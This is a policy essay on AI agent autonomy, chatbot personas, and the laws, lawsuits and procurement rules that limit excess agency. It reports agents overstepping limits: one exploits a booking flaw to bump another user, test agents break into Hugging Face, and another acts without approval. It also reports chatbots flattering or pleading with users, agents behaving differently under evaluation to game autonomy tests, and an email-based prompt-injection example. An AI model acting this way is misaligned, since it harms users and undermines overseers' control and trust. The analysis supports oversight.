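A simple calculation can explain why the same person might refuse an agent for a taxi and want one for a program. Suppose a task takes time T to do by hand. Giving it to an agent takes time i for the instructions and c for checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability r. If it fails, the user has to do the task after all and spends a further L on clearing up. Handing the task over saves time on average when

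i + c + (1 − r)(T + L) < T

which means the success rate must satisfy

r > 1 − (T − i − c)/(T + L)

The table applies this to three cases. The 50 seconds comes from Uber, and the other times are invented.

| Task | By hand (T) | Instructions (i) | Checking (c) | Clearing up (L) | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a ride | 50 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 94% |
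| A program with automatic tests | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 22% |
| The same program, checked line by line | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 30 minutes | 81% |

An agent that writes a working program only one time in three would still be worth using if tests caught every failure, but it would waste the user's time if someone had to read every line. If instructing an agent to book a ride and checking its work took 50 seconds in total, no success rate would be high enough, because the customer could have booked the ride in that time.

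The formula leaves out enjoyment. Saving time on a task doesn't benefit someone who enjoys it, such as a traveller who likes browsing holiday homes or the worker who wanted "no content creation". It also leaves out skill, which mattered to the man learning Spanish.

Checking an agent's work is unlikely to catch every error. TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026) mentions an Australian user who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a security flaw in the booking system, removed the person at the top of the waiting list and gave the user that place. Someone who checked only whether the booking had gone through would have missed this. Agents are unusually well suited to software because programmers can often test the result and restore an earlier version, while a customer can't easily test whether an agent picked the best hotel.

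A survey about customer service also suggests that people would accept more autonomy from software that worked. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service. Only 13.6% trusted AI to handle a complex request, and 30.4% did not trust it at all. But 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa has an interest in that answer, and people can easily say yes to a hypothetical product. Still, the result makes it less likely that most people object to automated service on principle, and many may just be tired of software that fails.

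### Why an approval click is weak evidence

How often people approve an agent's proposals doesn't clearly show how much autonomy they want. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this could mean either that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible or that people have stopped reading the requests.

Anthropic ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each coding session, replaced a routine request with a disguised dangerous command. Testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check caught 89%. Testers therefore approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, not far below the 97% of requests that users approve in ordinary work. Because people approve harmful actions almost as readily as harmless ones, their approvals are very weak evidence of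 what they want.

Paid testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic published the study to support its decision to ask for fewer approvals. But its data from real use point the same way. Among sessions flagged for review in May and June 2026, the company found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Judged by outcomes, these results still count against the assumption that an agent is safer whenever it asks more often. Frequent requests for approval can leave users with less control than a few requests about important actions.

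Commercial products also give users a poor choice of settings. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control what an agent may do, and tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products mostly offered a choice between constant interruptions and letting another AI model decide what to allow, with little explanation and few ways to adjust it. The paper cites earlier research showing that people grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them.

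ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which runs a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. In the browser, it took actions without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in the ordinary mode. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had an automated reviewer that was off by default and easy to turn off again, but the setting applied to every tool in the session.

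The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", which most people would take to mean that Claude would ask before acting. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and Michael and Roesner found a hidden label marking the action as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The inference may have been reasonable, since a draft is easy to delete. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time could not choose that. Michael and Roesner conclude that such designs give the "appearance" of control while reducing users' actual control. These products change quickly, so some of the details may be out of date.

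Suppose a programmer wants an agent to edit files freely but ask before it deletes anything or sends an email. If the product offers only constant prompts or an automated reviewer for everything, neither choice will accurately reflect what the programmer wants. The programmer may choose the reviewer only to stop the prompts, but the choice will look like a preference for high autonomy.

This also weakens the evidence from Claude Code. Some of the users whose share of sessions without manual approval rose from 20% to 40% may have wanted to be interrupted less more than they wanted autonomy. They interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they still cared what it did, and the study of planning decisions suggests they still set its direction. So the demand for autonomy in software is probably real, but the share of sessions without approval overstates how much control people would give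 up if they had better options.

Better options seem feasible. Six of the 21 proposals let people write their rules in ordinary language, and six clearly let them change or withdraw a permission later. None had precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement while requiring little effort from the user, though two came close. To learn how much autonomy its customers prefer, a firm could let them set a separate rule for each kind of action, then check which rules they kept after a month.

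## Laws and lawsuits that make excess agency costly

A firm that earns more from extra agency has little reason to give users finer permissions, although it could do so at any time. A law can provide users with information that changes their choices, or it can reduce what the firm gains from the extra agency.

In the small model, the firm chose an agency level of 7 when the user's best level was 5, because each unit of agency earned it an extra 2. Suppose each unit also carries an expected legal cost h, which is the size of a possible fine or court award multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The firm's choice becomes

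a = 5 + (k − c − h)/(2s)

With s = 0.5, k = 2 and c = 0, as before, a legal cost of 1 lowers the firm's chosen level of agency to 6, and a cost of 2 lowers it to 5. A cost of 3 lowers it to 4, where the user is no better off than at 6, so the law can also push agency too low.

Disclosure doesn't change k when the extra gain comes from advertisers or investors, but it can reduce k when the gain comes from buyers who expect too much. If buyers who expected a value of 14a − a² learned to expect 12a − a², k would fall from 2 to 1. A notice that a chatbot isn't human probably won't lower buyers' expectations this way, because it doesn't tell them how much they will like the product in a month.

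| Legal tool | Parts of agency it mostly reaches | Effect on the firm's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Persona | None, unless informed users leave |
| Ban on a design | Persona, some persistence | Removes the gain from that design, if someone enforces the ban |
| Limits for minors | Persona and persistence | Cuts the gain from children only |
| Liability after harm | All three | Adds a cost when a harmed person can prove a case |

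### California's two chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the signed text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The law firm Skadden advised companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human even when they think most people already know, because the "reasonable person" test is unclear (Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025)).

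The three-hour reminder will rarely appear, because visits to Character.AI's website lasted about 18 minutes on average.

Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can recover at least $1,000, which is about 190 years of income from one Character.AI user at the company's best monthly rate of 44 cents. But users can sue only over the duties the law imposes. A chatbot that begs people not to leave complies as long as its operator shows the required notices, blocks the sexual content the law lists for minors, and has a procedure for users who mention suicide.

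An earlier version of the bill included a duty to take reasonable steps against "rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals" and against "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to *SB 243*, an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither clause is in the signed law. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, blamed industry pressure and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

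California went much further with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Its name commemorates Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to turn off two kinds of persistence by default, memory between conversations and push notifications. The default settings also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change them. (Users aged 16 or 17 may have memory by default if the operator adds safeguards against its misuse.)

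The law also restricts persona. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship
- using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- discouraging breaks or "suggesting the child needs to return frequently"
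- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

Several of these rules reduce the firm's gain directly. The purchase rule blocks one of the ways Hiniker's team described to make money from a needy chatbot. The law also bars operators from using personal information from a child's chats to target ads, though an ad may still match an interest the child mentions in that session. A two-hour daily cap makes further screen time worthless to the firm, but it equals the average that Character.AI reported for all its users, so it will mostly affect heavy users. A child who returns for ten minutes every day still counts towards a target for daily users.

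The most direct pleas in the farewell experiments, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", look like clear violations. The line that kept people chatting longest, "I want to say one more thing", is harder to classify because it doesn't tell the child to stay, and what the chatbot adds may sometimes be useful.

The final wording on flattery may be easier to enforce than the draft. The June version defined a sycophantic answer partly by its "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). A prosecutor would have had to link the flattery to engagement, which is difficult even with good inside reporting, as the history of GPT-4o shows. Under the signed law, a prosecutor needs to show only the flattery, although people will disagree about what is "disproportionate".

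### How an adult product can stay the same

SB 243's rules for minors applied only when the operator knew that a user was a minor, which gave firms a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that reason by requiring operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), phones and app stores will send apps a signal with the user's age bracket. For web browser users, the draft standard allows methods such as facial analysis or an identity document, but not simply asking users their age. Eichen and Leong think the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the firm markets it.

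An operator that identifies children and keeps them out avoids nearly all the other duties, so a company selling romance to adults has a good reason to exclude children and leave its characters unchanged. Excluding teenagers from a general-purpose chatbot would be more costly, so its operator seems more likely to make a separate version for them.

Neither law does much to discourage autonomy. Both exempt bots that a company uses only for customer service, so the pharmacy's agent, Dot, might fall outside them despite its friendly texts. Even if the laws applied, they would do almost nothing to stop Dot from ordering tablets without asking.

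### Other states, China and the European Union

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, before Adam's Law. Many resemble SB 243 in that they require repeated notices that the chatbot isn't human and procedures for crises, and exempt customer service and business tools. Some also limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors, as California's earlier draft would have done for everyone.

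Politics helps explain why so many of the stricter rules protect only children. A White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors as a result. Congress could still replace the state laws. One House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require break reminders for minors after three hours and block states from legislating on the same matters.

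New York passed its law first, in 2025, as part of the state budget. It requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours during a long one. These duties cover adults, but like SB 243, they inform users while leaving companies with the same reasons to build a persona that clings to them.

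In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for human-like AI services that reach further into product design. The draft barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required providers of emotional companionship to let users leave easily. These rules covered adults as well as children. The ban on design goals is hard to apply when a chatbot has learned clingy behavior from fiction or users' ratings, but the rule about leaving applies regardless of the provider's intentions.

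The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025, again for users of any age. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine could easily exceed the gain from a manipulative design, but the conditions for a violation are hard to meet. The curiosity hook in the farewell experiment clearly changed behaviour, but it kept people for only about 80 extra seconds, which a regulator would struggle to call significant harm. Significant harm would be easier to show in a case about months of dependence, but it would be harder to prove that the design caused it.

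### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are trying to use older consumer protection laws against similar conduct. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

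The states cite the models' personas as evidence, alleging that the sycophancy of some models and their imitation of human emotion show OpenAI working to manipulate users, increase engagement and make users dependent. No court has accepted these allegations. The release of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, supports part of their claim, but carelessness would explain it at least as well as a plan to manipulate people.

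The legal theory affects what a win would change. If OpenAI lost only because it had overstated ChatGPT's safety, it could comply by making more modest claims and keep the persona. An order against the design itself would change the product. A large payment could have an effect between these two, depending on whether the company expected to pay again.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June, accusing it, according to JCOTS, of promoting ChatGPT in a way that led people to believe it had clinical expertise. Texas has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The addiction claim comes closest to the outcome test, but Texas would need evidence that the product caused the heavy use and harm. The trial by OpenAI and MIT can't provide that evidence because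 its participants chose how long to talk.

Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The eight states cite the company's admissions that in July 2026, agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa's count deals with autonomy more directly than the rest of the suits, but it concerns the developer's own experiments. A win for Iowa would therefore make testing agents more expensive without necessarily changing how often a customer's agent asks before it acts.

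### Meta's settlement as a model

In a similar case in 2023, the states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children. Meta settled with California and 28 other states in August 2026, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix see the same legal strategy in the suits against OpenAI, including the claims about safety, engagement and children's data.

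Meta's settlement shows that a claim about addictive design can become very expensive, though it isn't a finding that Meta broke the law. If Meta earned a hypothetical $300 a year from each American user, $18 billion would equal a year's income from 60 million of them. But the case took about three years, and Meta kept earning from its products throughout. A settlement that far off is a weak deterrent for a start-up that may not exist in three years.

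The comparison with OpenAI is also imperfect. ChatGPT writes its own answers, while a social media feed mostly shows posts by other people, so it is easier to hold OpenAI responsible for its product's content. But OpenAI can argue more convincingly than a social media company can that people return because they have work to do.

### Who pays when an agent acts alone

Since 1 January 2026, a second California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* presents it as a companion to SB 243. Suppose Dot orders a drug that the doctor stopped last week, and the patient takes it and falls ill. The pharmacy can't escape liability by saying that no employee chose to send the drug and that the agent acted by itself.

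AB 316 prevents a company from gaining protection against lawsuits by giving an AI more autonomy and its own staff less involvement in a decision. The law doesn't make the pharmacy automatically liable. The patient still has to prove the rest of the case, and the pharmacy can still argue that something else caused the illness or that it could not have foreseen the mistake.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which makes the directive relevant to an AI product's persona as well as its autonomy. A patient harmed by the wrong tablets could have a claim under the directive. It doesn't cover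 purely financial losses, so someone whose agent spent $31 on eggs would have to rely on other law.

Insurance could make firms pay for these risks before anyone is hurt. An insurer might charge less to cover an agent that asks before it spends money, as it does for a building with sprinklers. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

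An insurance exclusion makes a firm bear more of its own losses, which raises h. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to the pharmacy's drafting chatbot, which sends nothing by itself, and to an agent with access to the patient's bank card. It therefore discourages all AI use and gives firms little reason to choose a less autonomous version. Premiums that varied with an agent's permissions would give them more reason to do so, though insurers would first need reliable records of what agents do and how often they cause losses.

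### Speech, adults and small firms

The main constitutional objection to these state laws in the United States is that a chatbot's words may be protected speech. JCOTS notes that users may also have a right to receive that speech, and that it is too early to say whether anyone will challenge the laws in court on these grounds. In 2025, a federal judge in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that Character.AI's output was speech. Because rules about flattery or claims of feeling depend on what the chatbot says, they seem more open to this objection than rules about memory and push notifications.

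Broad rules can also remove useful products. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of listed harms. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), he said the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about the separate social media law he signed alongside Adam's Law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Adam's Law avoids much of this problem by listing behaviours and requiring reasonable measures against them.

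Adults have a stronger claim to choose for themselves. JCOTS suggests that Virginia require a default version with limited sycophancy and no simulated empathy, while letting adults with an account switch to something warmer. It also suggests that chatbots let users leave without manipulating them and summarize their use after each session. These rules would come close to requiring minimal-agency design by default. The default might still be too cold, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial preferred moderate warmth. The rule about leaving is easier to defend, since few people would choose a chatbot that pleads with them to stay.

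Compliance costs fall more heavily on small firms. The American Innovators Network, which opposed Adam's Law, argued that its costs would be disproportionate for start-ups. The law requires risk assessments, independent audits and tests of the controls with children and parents. If these cost $200,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, a company earning 44 cents per user per month would need about 38,000 users to pay for them. OpenAI could spread the same amount over hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI supported the law, perhaps sincerely, but a rule with high fixed costs also hurts a large firm less than its smaller rivals. A start-up can avoid most of the expense by excluding children, and firms can reuse an assessment done under a similar law.

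The simplest objection to disclosure is that it tells people what they already know. The volunteers in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to software, and the warm versions still left them sadder when conversations ended. The summaries of time spent that JCOTS suggested seem more promising, because people may not know how much time they have spent.

### Early signs of an effect on design

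No one seems to have published measurements yet of how any of these laws has changed chatbots or the time people spend with them. An industry coalition opposed a bill to expand SB 243, arguing that no one had yet been able to "observe how the original law operates in practice". That was fair, since the Senate committee heard the bill twelve days after SB 243 took effect. JCOTS argues in effect that waiting is also harmful, because voluntary promises did little to reduce the harms of social media while researchers gathered evidence.

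Some products have changed under legal pressure. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after families sued, and OpenAI launched its more restrained ChatGPT for teenagers shortly before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Both changes affected persona and applied only to users under 18. The timing suggests that lawsuits and expected laws had some influence, but bad publicity could have led to the same decisions.

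Fear of liability can also lead a company to change how it labels a product more than the product itself. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, recounts a Harvard case study of Replika. The company's researchers found that heavy users were often struggling with illness, trauma or divorce, and its executives considered making Replika a mental health app. They decided against it, and the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, warned of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". But vulnerable people were already using the app, and declining to call it a treatment did not make it safer for them.

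The required reports may not show whether chatbots have become less persistent in keeping users engaged. From July 2027, SB 243 makes operators report how often they refer users to crisis services, which doesn't measure that persistence. Adam's Law keeps its audit reports confidential, though the attorney general will publish an annual summary from 2028. A better test would compare Californians just under 18 with those just over, before and after the new defaults begin. If 17-year-olds used chatbots much less while their sleep, schoolwork and friendships stayed the same or improved, that would be good evidence that the extra persistence had served the firm more than the user.

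## Buying rules and standards that favour less agency

A government can influence AI products without passing a law, because it also buys them. Hospitals, school systems and banks can do the same as customers. Contracts can also settle details that laws usually don't cover, such as whether the vendor may turn on new features after the sale.

### What a large buyer can do that a single user can't

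A large buyer can test a product before paying for it. Suppose an office is considering an assistant for 10,000 staff at $30 a month each, or $3.6 million a year. A $50,000 trial comparing it with a simpler version would cost 1.4% of the first year's bill. A household paying $360 a year would never run such a trial. Testing corrects the kind of mistake buyers made in the feature fatigue experiments, and so removes one source of the firm's extra gain (k in the small model).

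The office can also write down what it wants and refuse the vendor's defaults. For example, the contract could require the vendor to keep new agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, turned off until the office asks for them.

Buyers don't always use this power. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, acquired software for tracking building maintenance. The software came with a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. The chatbot may well be useful, but the task test is hard to apply to a feature when the buyer never defined a task for it.

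The buyer's interests can also differ from the user's, so a buying rule helps users only if someone writes their interests into it. For example, a benefits office that pays for a chatbot for claimants saves money when they stop phoning, whether they got an answer or gave up. The purchase can then pass the choice test for the office but fail it for the claimant. Employers who buy agents their staff don't want create the same problem.

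### Guidance that limits autonomy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to consider AI agents only when they have defined the outcomes they want, set explicit limits on the agent's decisions and made someone accountable. Departments should also be able to test, monitor and manage the risks for as long as they use the agent.

The guide explains four levels of autonomy using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the first level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting and notifies the user. At the fourth, it monitors people's availability and reschedules within set limits. Departments should start with agents that can only view and draft, and add the power to send or update only for the step that needs it.

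Canada also wants a person to confirm any action that sends something, spends money or changes a record, unless the likely impact is low and the action is trivial to reverse. The exception is sensible, because Anthropic's study of approvals suggests that asking people to approve everything can leave them with less control. In its guide, Canada also tells departments to plan for reviewer fatigue.

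In one of the guide's invented examples, an agent is supposed to only draft replies to the public. During a busy period it also starts closing cases, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. In the well-run version, the team gets an alert and reopens the cases, so clients still receive complete service. The "draft only" limit doesn't prevent the closures in either version. Clients are protected because staff can notice the mistake and undo it, which Canada calls *recoverability*.

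The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, are more cautious. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to plan on "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security standards mature.

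The agencies also recommend considering other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process, which a vendor has little reason to suggest. For example, if an office asks people to confirm their address four times a year, asking once a year may help more than using an agent to collect the other three answers.

One of their scenarios shows how excess access causes harm. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid delays, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions appear to come from a trusted agent. The scenario is hypothetical, but it explains why the agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, since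 an agent that makes this decision can skip a check that is needed.

Canada's two sets of advice are hard to reconcile. Its cyber security centre co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, while its guide for departments suggests that agents could check applications for completeness against eligibility rules. Those applications contain sensitive personal information. A department could perhaps follow both by letting the agent flag missing documents and leaving every decision to staff, but a strict reading of the cyber agencies' advice would rule out even that.

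OWASP, a software security body, gives developers more specific guidance in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which traces the problem to three causes: functions the product doesn't need, permissions it doesn't need, and high-impact actions that nobody has to approve. If an assistant summarises a user's email through an add-on that can also send messages, a malicious email could make the assistant forward private information to an attacker. Asking the user to approve each message would reduce the danger, but an add-on that can only read email couldn't send the information.

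OWASP (2025) followed this with a list of the ten main security risks for agents, developed with more than 100 experts. The list introduced the rule of least agency, which limits agents to the minimum autonomy and to "safe, bounded tasks", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. As with the task test, a vendor can get around this rule by describing the task broadly enough to justify almost any amount of autonomy. Buyers can prevent this by defining the task themselves.

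### Guidance on lock-in and human-like design

The White House budget office issued memo M-25-22, the main US rule on government AI purchases, in April 2025 to promote competition, track performance and manage risk. It doesn't tell government buyers to choose products with less agency. According to GAO, it directs them to seek offers with clear prices and data that they can move elsewhere, and to include contract terms on vendor lock-in. It also encourages them to test products before awarding a contract. Any independent tests they run should use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles the data used in practice.

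These terms mostly affect persistence. If a government agency can take its records and settings to a competitor, the vendor gains less from accumulating them. But an agency could follow the memo and still buy a highly autonomous agent with a name and a cheerful voice, as long as the price was clear and the data portable.

England's Department for Education has gone furthest in restricting AI personas. *Generative AI* (2026) sets out its product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges, which it updated in January. The department expects suppliers not to create products that imply emotions, consciousness, personhood or agency. Products for pupils should avoid names and avatars that suggest a person, and phrases such as "I think" and "You can trust me". They also shouldn't try to build a relationship with the pupil or invite conversations about personal matters. The department allows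 short, clearly marked role play, for example in language lessons.

The standards also include something like the outcome test. Products should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. This would annoy the man who wanted a Spanish letter for his landlord, but it could help a pupil who has to learn to write one.

The standards also rule out sycophancy, manipulative interface design and features that maximise engagement, according to *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a guide by the tutoring company Third Space Learning. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) notes that they call for time limits too. Suppliers should report how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them. A school could use these figures to check whether heavy users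 are learning or copying.

The ban on "I think" goes further than the evidence from Kirk and colleagues' trial supports, although their participants were adults. The rule is still easy to follow, because an AI mathematics tutor can explain fractions without a first name. However, limiting a product's persona doesn't necessarily reduce monitoring. Schools Week's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* reports that products should look for emotional cues and spikes in night-time use, which requires watching pupils closely.

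Schools Week also describes the standards as non-statutory. The standards themselves therefore don't legally bind suppliers, but a supplier that ignores them may lose schools that use them as a checklist. The Canadian, Five Eyes and OWASP documents are also guidance, and their effect on vendors depends largely on whether buyers put them into contracts.

### Autonomy certificates

Buyers who want an agent with limited autonomy need a way to check that they are being offered one. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Their five levels run from level 1, where the user does the planning, to level 5, where the user only watches. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue the certificates.

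The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests and set the agent's level by how much help it needs to reach a chosen success rate.

A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. If the developer added a tool that can edit a database, the certificate would lapse until the issuer had reviewed the new version. A minor change could get a quicker review.

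A benefits office could ask in its tender for an assistant certified at level 2 or below with the exact tools and records system it will use. The office would read the autonomy case and require a renewed certificate for every significant update. It could also use the level to decide where to concentrate its own tests. For an agent at level 2 or 3, it should check when and how the software requests help, while at levels 4 and 5 it should focus more on long-term planning.

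Vendors could manipulate an agent's level through the choice of pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 75% of the test tasks alone and 92% when a person approves its main steps. It belongs at level 5 if the pass mark is 70%, but at level 4 if the mark is 90%. A vendor who wants to look cautious would argue for the higher mark, and one who wants to advertise a "fully autonomous" agent would argue for the lower.

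A vendor could also train the agent to ask for help it doesn't need during the test. This may happen without anyone planning it. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents can behave differently during evaluation. Keeping the test tasks private makes cheating harder, but a buyer would also need to compare the test results with logs from real use. Competing issuers that charge developers would each have a reason to be lenient.

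Even an accurate certificate can make a product seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. If staff approve everything, a level 4 agent works much like a level 5 agent. The certificate also covers only autonomy, so a chatbot that begs users not to leave could still get a level 1 certificate.

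### A specification for a benefits-enquiry assistant

The invented specification below is for a public office that wants software to answer questions such as "Can I still claim if I work ten hours a week?" and help people fill in forms. It combines ideas from the guidance with the pressures described in earlier sections.

| Subject | Requirement | Pressure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The assistant may look up the rules, read the claimant's own file and draft forms. It has no access that would let it submit, change or decide a claim. | Vendors add autonomy so that they can sell an "agent" |
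| Approval | The claimant checks and sends every form. The office decides which later additions need approval. | Vendors choose defaults that let software do more alone |
| Memory | Off by default. The claimant can turn it on, read it and delete it. | Stored history makes leaving costly |
| Persona | No human name, face or claims of feeling. The tone is plain and polite. | Warmth brings people back whether or not they need help |
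| Messages | The assistant sends none that the claimant hasn't requested. | Unprompted messages raise retention |
| Payment | The vendor earns $2 for each resolved case. | Payment by the token rewards wasted steps |
| Data | The office can export its records, settings and test results free of charge at any time. | The office itself becomes locked in |

Turning memory off is less of a loss here than it would be for a general chatbot, because the office already keeps a file on each claimant. The assistant can read the current file instead of relying on a note from last year, which should prevent some errors caused by outdated information.

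The rule on messages is harder to defend. Someone who forgets to renew a claim could lose money for rent, so a reminder may pass the outcome test even if the claimant never asked for it. The office could send renewal notices from its own system, with the date and a link, much like adding a text reminder to the pharmacy's refill form. The assistant would then not need to start a conversation.

Many people who contact a benefits office are already worried, so the assistant's tone should be plain but not cold. It can be courteous and offer to put them in touch with a member of staff without pretending to care.

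Payment per case is the term most likely to backfire. The vendor will earn most from easy questions and may neglect a claimant with irregular income and a disability, whose case takes longer and may fail anyway. It could also split one enquiry into two cases to be paid twice. Under a loose definition of "resolved", like the one Intercom has used, the vendor would also earn money when people give up.

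Waiting 30 days to see whether the claimant comes back would help, but it wouldn't catch the worst mistake, which is wrongly telling her that she doesn't qualify. She may never contact the office again, so her case would look resolved.

Staff therefore have to check some of the answers themselves. Suppose they review a random share q of the cases marked as resolved. For each false one they find, they cancel the $2 fee and charge a penalty F. If the vendor would otherwise earn nothing from the case, cheating doesn't pay when

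2(1 − q) < qF

If reviewers check 5% of cases (q = 5%), the penalty has to exceed $38. If the office also pays the vendor 50 cents for every proper handover to staff, the vendor earns something for honesty and the necessary penalty falls to $28. The fee also gives the vendor less reason to avoid difficult claimants. These figures assume that reviewers can recognise a wrong answer, which may take an experienced caseworker 20 minutes per case. At 10,000 cases a month, checking 5% would take about 167 hours a month.

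The specification may also deter some vendors from bidding, and others may charge extra for an unusual version. The extra charge should be small for removing memory and persona, which many products can already switch off. Limiting actions could cost more, because the vendor may have to build a read-only connection to the records system.

### Whether buying rules change products

The best-known American precedent involves computers. In 1992, the Environmental Protection Agency launched the Energy Star label for equipment that uses little power when idle. In Executive Order 12845 (1993), President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the standard, with exceptions for cost and availability. The order also required suppliers to ship the equipment with the low-power mode turned on. Within a few years, most new personal computers met the standard, including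 those sold to private customers.

It isn't clear how much of this change the order caused. Large manufacturers had joined the programme before Clinton signed the order, and laptops had already made low-power parts available. The label may also have appealed to private buyers. Energy Star shows that a market can move quickly towards a standard with federal support, but it doesn't show how much federal purchases contributed.

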